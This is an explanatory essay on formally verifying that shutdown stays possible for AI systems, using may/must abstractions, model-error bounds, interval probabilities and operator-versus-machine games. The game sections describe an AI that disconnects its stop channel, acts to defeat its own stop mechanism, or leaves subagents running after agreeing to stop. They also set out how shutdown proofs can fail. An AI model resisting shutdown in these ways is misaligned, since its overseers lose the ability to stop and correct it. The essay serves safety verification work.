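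Some critics doubt that a cautious model of something like human psychology could be narrow enough to prove anything useful. Defenders have replied that the model only has to be correct, not exact. For example, "the temperature stays below 50" can be correct without giving the temperature. They also imagine DNA synthesis machines that reject every sequence whose proteins might get into human cells. The machines would reject some useful gene therapies too, but they wouldn't produce a dangerous virus.

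In the DNA example, too much caution makes the machine somewhat less useful, and users can see when it refuses a harmless request. In a shutdown proof, the same kind of caution can produce a result of "true" when shutdown is not always possible, and the error goes unnoticed until someone needs to shut the system down.

### Why a cautious model can prove "no harm" but not "shutdown stays possible"

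"Harm never happens" is the ACTL formula AG ¬*harm*, so a proof on a model that includes every real outcome plus some extra ones also holds in reality. A proof of AG EF *off* ("shutdown always remains possible") might not, because the model's only path to *off* may depend on an outcome that can't really happen.

Suppose someone modelling the no-repair variant doesn't know whether a power failure could stop the machine once its channel is broken. To be cautious, she adds a step from b to o. This is right for a requirement like "the machine never stops unexpectedly", but it also makes AG EF *off* true because of an event that may be impossible. In a may/must model, the step would be may-only and the answer would be unknown, which correctly reflects her uncertainty.

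A cautious model can still do part of the work if we split the requirement. Let *signal* mean that a stop signal has reached the hardware. AG EF *off* follows from two claims:

1. AG(*signal* → AF *off*): whenever a stop signal arrives, the hardware always ends up off.
2. AG EF *signal*: from every reachable state, a stop signal can still arrive.

The first claim is an ACTL formula, so an over-approximation can prove it. Dalrymple and colleagues list AI hardware with a remote-operated kill-switch among the tasks that don't need a complex specification, which seems right for the first claim. But the first claim can hold even in the no-repair variant, because no signal ever arrives in b. The second claim is itself a recovery property, so it has all the difficulties of AG EF.

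Time-limited hardware, also on their list, avoids more of the problem. It switches itself off unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run. The requirement then concerns all paths, since the machine must go off on every path where valid renewals stop. One can also use a cautious model to prove that the AI system never forges a renewal, if that is true. The drawback is that a missed renewal stops a machine that people may need. Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI have suggested a similar rule for deployment, under which an AI system runs for a fixed period and then shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

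Another option is a design from control engineering in which a capable but unverified controller runs the system and a simple backup controller can take over. Before each step, a monitor checks whether the system will stay in states from which the backup can recover, and hands control to the backup if it won't. The proof needs two claims about all paths: the system always stays in those states, and every run under the backup from any of them reaches a safe state. If both hold, the backup is a recovery policy.

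### What recent formal work proves about shutdown

Many tools for verifying AI agents can't express the requirement. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey of methods for agents built on large language models, lists six tools whose specifications are in LTL, which has no formula equivalent to AG EF *off*.

One way to verify such an agent is to treat the language model as a component that can produce any output and check the finite-state program around it. This is sound for properties that must hold on all paths. For AG EF *off*, however, the check could pass only because some output leads to shutdown, even if the real language model never produces that output.

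*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) uses branching-time formulas. It models a host agent that splits a user's request into subtasks and delegates them to other agents and tools. It defines 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for the life cycle of a task. In words, one property is that the host agent can always reach a state where it replies to the user, but the formula is EF *reply* rather than AG EF *reply*.

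A host agent that can either answer or get stuck forever satisfies this formula. To match its description in words, the formula would have to be AG EF *reply*. Another of their properties requires every request to get a response on every path, but it doesn't rule out a state where the user can no longer make a request.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) studies the AI system's incentives using an off-switch game, in which the system can affect whether a human switches it off. An agent is corrigible if it remains open to correction, shutdown and modification. The paper proves exact corrigibility for a single round of the game. It also bounds the probability of a safety violation, in terms of learning and planning errors, for agents that create further agents over many rounds.

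A result of this kind does not establish whether AG EF *off* holds. An agent with no wish to prevent shutdown can still end up running with a broken shutdown channel, and an agent that wants to prevent shutdown may have no way to do so.

*Human Control* (2023) gives a causal model of the shutdown problem, with one variable for the agent's decision to obey and another for whether the system and any subagents have shut down. If a transition system instead labels a state *off* as soon as the main agent agrees to stop, it can satisfy AG EF *off* while a subagent keeps running.

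### How model error removes guaranteed steps

A guaranteed step in a world model learned from data has to remain guaranteed despite the model's error. For example, a robot moves along a line, and its off switch works only near its base station, in the cell [0, 2). Its next position is x + u + w, where x is its current position, u is a control input of size at most 2.5, and w is an error of size at most e. The error w can be different at every step. The abstract states are cells of width 2.

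The step from [2, 4) to [0, 2) is guaranteed if, from every position in the first cell, some control input takes the robot into the second cell whatever the error:

$$\forall x\in[2,4)\;\;\exists u\;\;\forall w:\quad 0\le x+u+w<2$$

The hardest case is a robot just below 4. Full control takes it to just below 1.5, and the error can add at most e, so the step is guaranteed as long as e is at most 0.5. At e = 0.6, full control takes a robot at 3.95 to 1.45, but the error might leave it at 2.05, outside the target cell. The step is then no longer guaranteed for the whole cell, though it is still possible, since a robot at 3 can aim for 1 and is sure to land in the target cell.

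Repeating this calculation for the other cells shows how the model changes as the error grows:

| Error e | Cells the robot may reach from [2, 4) | Cells it is guaranteed to be able to reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | five, from [−2, 0) to [6, 8) | [0, 2), [2, 4), [4, 6) |
| 0.6 | the same five | [2, 4) |
| 1 | the same five | none |
| 1.6 | seven, from [−4, −2) to [8, 10) | none |

More error therefore adds may transitions and removes must transitions. A model that keeps only the may transitions can make recovery look easier as the engineers' knowledge gets worse. With e = 1.6, a robot at 6 seems able to reach the base in one step, because full control takes it to 3.5 and a favorable error takes it to 1.9. If w represents what the engineers don't know, that favorable error may never occur.

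Refinement can compensate for some of the error. At e = 0.6, we can split [2, 4) into [2, 3) and [3, 4). A robot in [2, 3) can aim for 1 and is sure to reach the base. A robot in [3, 4) can aim for 1.5 and lands between 0.9 and 2.1, either at the base or in [2, 3). This gives a hyper-must transition from [3, 4) to the set containing those two cells, and recovery takes at most two steps.

At e = 1, the possible landing positions span at least the width of the target cell, so no starting position guarantees that the robot will land in it. Splitting cells no longer helps, so the engineers need a more accurate model or a larger area where the switch works.

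The amount of data can decide which case applies. Suppose tests at some combinations of position and control match x + u exactly, and the error changes by at most 2 per unit of distance from a test point. If every combination is within 0.25 of a test point, e is at most 0.5 and the original guarantee holds. If the distance to the nearest test point can be as large as 0.3, the bound on e is 0.6 and the guarantee is lost.

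Many guarantees for learned abstractions cover only the may transitions. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) surveys methods that build finite models from samples, some of which prove, with a stated confidence, that the model includes all the behaviour of the real system. This guarantee supports proofs that harm never happens, but it doesn't show that a path to *off* in the model exists in the real system.

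Dalrymple and colleagues also consider a model that has a small probability ε of being wrong at each step. An AI system proven to meet a specification over n steps of the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 37% for ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000. AG EF *off* covers runs of unlimited length, so for any fixed ε above 0 the bound falls towards zero as n grows. A shutdown proof relative to such a model therefore needs a time limit or regular checks that the model is still right.

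### When the model gives probabilities

Suppose that a working system goes off with probability 0.10 at each step and breaks for good with probability 0.05. Otherwise, it keeps working. If h is the probability that the system ever goes off, then

$$h = 0.10 + 0.85\,h,\qquad\text{so}\qquad h=\tfrac{0.10}{0.15}=\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

AG EF *off* is false here because the system can never leave the broken state once it enters it. In a finite system with fixed probabilities, where every step in the graph has a positive probability and off is permanent, AG EF *off* is true exactly when the system eventually turns off with probability 1.

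If we merge the working and broken states into one running state, we have to give it some probability r of going off at each step. The probability that the system is still running after n steps is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to zero as n grows for any fixed r above 0. The merged model therefore wrongly predicts that the system will go off with probability 1. The two-state over-approximation was also wrong, but it implied only that shutdown always remains possible.

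No other choice of r would fix this, because the fraction of real running systems that switch off at each step falls over time. It is 10% at the first step, about 4% after ten steps and about 1% after twenty, because a growing share of those still running are broken. An engineer who estimates r from early logs will get a good fit but a wrong long-run prediction.

A sound abstraction can instead give the merged state an interval of probabilities. Working systems shut down with probability 0.10 at each step and broken ones with probability 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 0.10. At the lower end the system never shuts down, and at the upper end it eventually does with probability 1. The resulting bounds on the probability of eventual shutdown are 0 and 1, which include the correct answer of 2/3 but provide no information.

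A transition is a may transition if the upper end of its probability interval is above 0, and a must transition if the lower end is also above 0. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows how lower ends of 0 can arise in models learned from data. The method uses a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how quickly the next state can change as the current one does. Because this bound is cautious, it can add transitions that never appeared in the samples, with intervals that start at 0. Choosing a strategy requires assuming the worst value in each interval, so a shutdown guarantee can't rely on these transitions.

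Splitting the merged state helps even if the estimates remain imprecise. If a working system turns off with probability 0.09 to 0.11 and breaks with probability 0.04 to 0.06, the chance that it ever turns off is between 60% and about 73%. Recording whether the channel works is more useful here than measuring the average off-rate more accurately.

*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) builds interval models from noisy observations and an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. It then uses standard model checking to find control policies that satisfy requirements such as reaching a goal while avoiding danger. The results hold with a confidence level that the user sets in advance. Proving recovery this way would require making *off* the goal and finding a policy that works from every state that normal operation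 can reach.

Checking the probability of reaching *off* only from the initial state can miss later states where that probability is zero. In the example, the system reaches *off* with probability 2/3 from the initial state, but with probability 0 once it is broken. PCTL, a version of CTL with probabilities, can express the stricter requirement that *every* reachable state has at least a 50% chance of leading to *off*. The example fails this requirement, although its initial state meets the 50% threshold.

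### Whether the operator can force the machine off

AG EF *off* means that from every reachable state, some sequence of choices leads to *off*, but the AI system may be the one making those choices. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that an AI system differs from other machines because it can model its own stop mechanism and act to defeat it. This is a reason to treat the AI system as a player with its own moves.

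Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) makes this distinction. Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability*, explain its main operator, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, as stating that the group A has a strategy to enforce some outcome. The stronger shutdown requirement is

$$AG\,\langle\!\langle \textit{operator}\rangle\!\rangle F\,\textit{off},$$

which means that from every reachable state, the operator can bring about *off* whatever the machine does.

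We can turn the repair variant into a game with four states:

| State | Who moves | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| a: channel works | operator | throw the switch (to o), wait (to m) |
| m: channel works | machine | carry on (to a), disconnect the channel (to b) |
| b: channel disconnected | machine | reconnect it (to a), leave it (to b) |
| o: off | operator | stay off (to o) |

AG EF *off* is true because every running state has a path through a to o. A backward search from o finds the states where the operator can force *off*. It adds an operator state if *some* move leads to a state already found, and a machine state only if *all* its moves do. The search adds state a but not m or b, because the machine can move from m to b and then stay in b forever. The operator can therefore force *off* at the start, but loses this ability by waiting once.

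If the operator also has a turn in b and can cut the power there, the stronger requirement becomes true. The operator can then reach o from both a and b, so m qualifies too. The machine can still disconnect the channel, but this doesn't stop the operator from reaching o.

De Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan, in *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games*, extend may and must transitions to games like this. A must move is available to the player in every concrete state that the abstract state represents, and can lead to a set of abstract states. A may move is available in at least one. To decide whether the operator can force *off*, we combine them according to who moves:

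| Who moves | To prove that the operator can force *off* | To prove that the operator cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | some must move leads only to states where the operator can | every may move leads to a state where the operator cannot |
| Machine | every may move leads to a state where the operator can | some must move leads only to states where the operator cannot |

The backward search starts from the off states and repeatedly applies the rules for "can". As in the search for recoverable states, a loop that never reaches *off* doesn't count as success.

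For example, the operator may have another state, a′, in which the switch is locked for maintenance and waiting is the only option. If we group a with a′, throwing the switch is only a may move. We can't rely on that move to prove that the operator can force *off* from this group, and we can't ignore it when trying to refute this, so the result is unknown.

The usual game abstraction, based on alternating simulation, can prove that one chosen player has a winning strategy by giving that player fewer moves and the opponent more. De Alfaro and colleagues point out that this is unsound in general when strategy quantifiers are nested. In the shutdown requirement, for example, the inner part needs moves that the operator is guaranteed to have, but AG has to consider every move the operator might make. If the operator can disconnect the channel by mistake in only some states of a group, an abstraction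 that leaves out this move because the other states lack it never reaches the resulting trap.

If the abstract model includes both kinds of move for both players, every definite verdict also holds in the concrete game, even if the formula nests one player's strategies inside the other's. For a single goal such as "eventually off", either the operator has a strategy that works in every concrete game that fits the model, the machine has a strategy that prevents *off* in every such game, or the abstract model doesn't settle who wins.

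De Alfaro and colleagues require each group to contain only states in which the same player moves. Merging a with b, for instance, would hide whether the operator or the machine chooses the next step. They also show how to translate the abstract game into an ordinary one in linear time, so three-valued checking doesn't need a new kind of solver. The translation doesn't remove the size limit on proofs of long recoveries.

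Their method applies to turn-based games. A real operator and AI system act at the same time, so the modeller has to decide who moves first. In the four-state game, the operator can force *off* from state a because the machine can't react until the operator has thrown the switch or waited. If the real machine can disconnect the channel while the operator reaches for the switch, the game should start in state m.

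The operator may also be unable to see which state the machine is in. An operator who can't tell whether the channel works can't follow a strategy of throwing the switch when it does and cutting the power when it doesn't. Jamroga and colleagues extend their results to players with imperfect information and present may/must abstraction as a special case of a logic that allows many truth values.

Whether this stronger requirement is worthwhile depends partly on how likely the machine is to resist shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that existing arguments about catastrophic failures to shut down AI systems need substantial further assumptions and evidence, and that worry about such failures has led to technical solutions that reduce performance considerably. A proof that the operator can force *off* holds however likely resistance is, because it covers every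 strategy the machine has in the model. But if the proof fails only because of a move the machine would never make, designing around that move may waste effort.

### A checklist for judging a shutdown claim

The order matters, because a wrong answer to an early question can make the later ones irrelevant.

1. What does *off* mean in the model? It should mean that the system has stopped, including its copies and subagents, and not only that it has agreed to stop. As Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains, powerful AI systems run on many computers, so there is no single plug to pull.

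2. What formula did the verifier check? EF *off* is too weak, and AG EF *off* is enough only if it doesn't matter who brings about the shutdown. Otherwise, the formula should be AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F *off*. A probability should come with the states from which it holds.

3. Who makes each choice on the way to *off*? If the path relies on the AI system reconnecting a channel or on a lucky power failure, the operator isn't in control. An automatic monitor can count as part of the operator's team only if there is separate evidence that it will act as intended.

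4. On which variables does the override depend, and does the abstraction keep them? These might include whether the channel works, who holds the passwords, how many copies are running and whether there is another power supply. For each variable, take two real situations that differ only in its value and see whether they fall into the same abstract state. If they do, the proof has to work for both. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) gives an example from file editing, where restoring a saved copy can erase a colleague's later work. A model that records only whether a saved copy exists would count this as a full recovery.

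5. What guarantees each step towards *off*? A must transition, a tested recovery policy or a positive lower bound on a probability can do so. A step that the modeller added because nobody could rule it out can't.

6. How much model error can the proof tolerate? In the robot example, the one-step guarantee holds up to an error of 0.5, so a measured error of 0.45 leaves little room. The engineers should also know how quickly the error grows when the system enters situations unlike those in the data.

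7. How long can shutdown take? AG EF *off* sets no deadline, so it can be true even if switching the system off takes a year. If speed matters, the specification needs a time limit, and the verifier has to check that limit from every reachable state.

8. Does shutdown still work when the world model is wrong? A common safety plan is to monitor the system and shut it down if reality stops matching the model. The proof that shutdown works then can't rely on the assumptions that have just failed. The switch needs evidence of its own, such as physical tests with the main system misbehaving.
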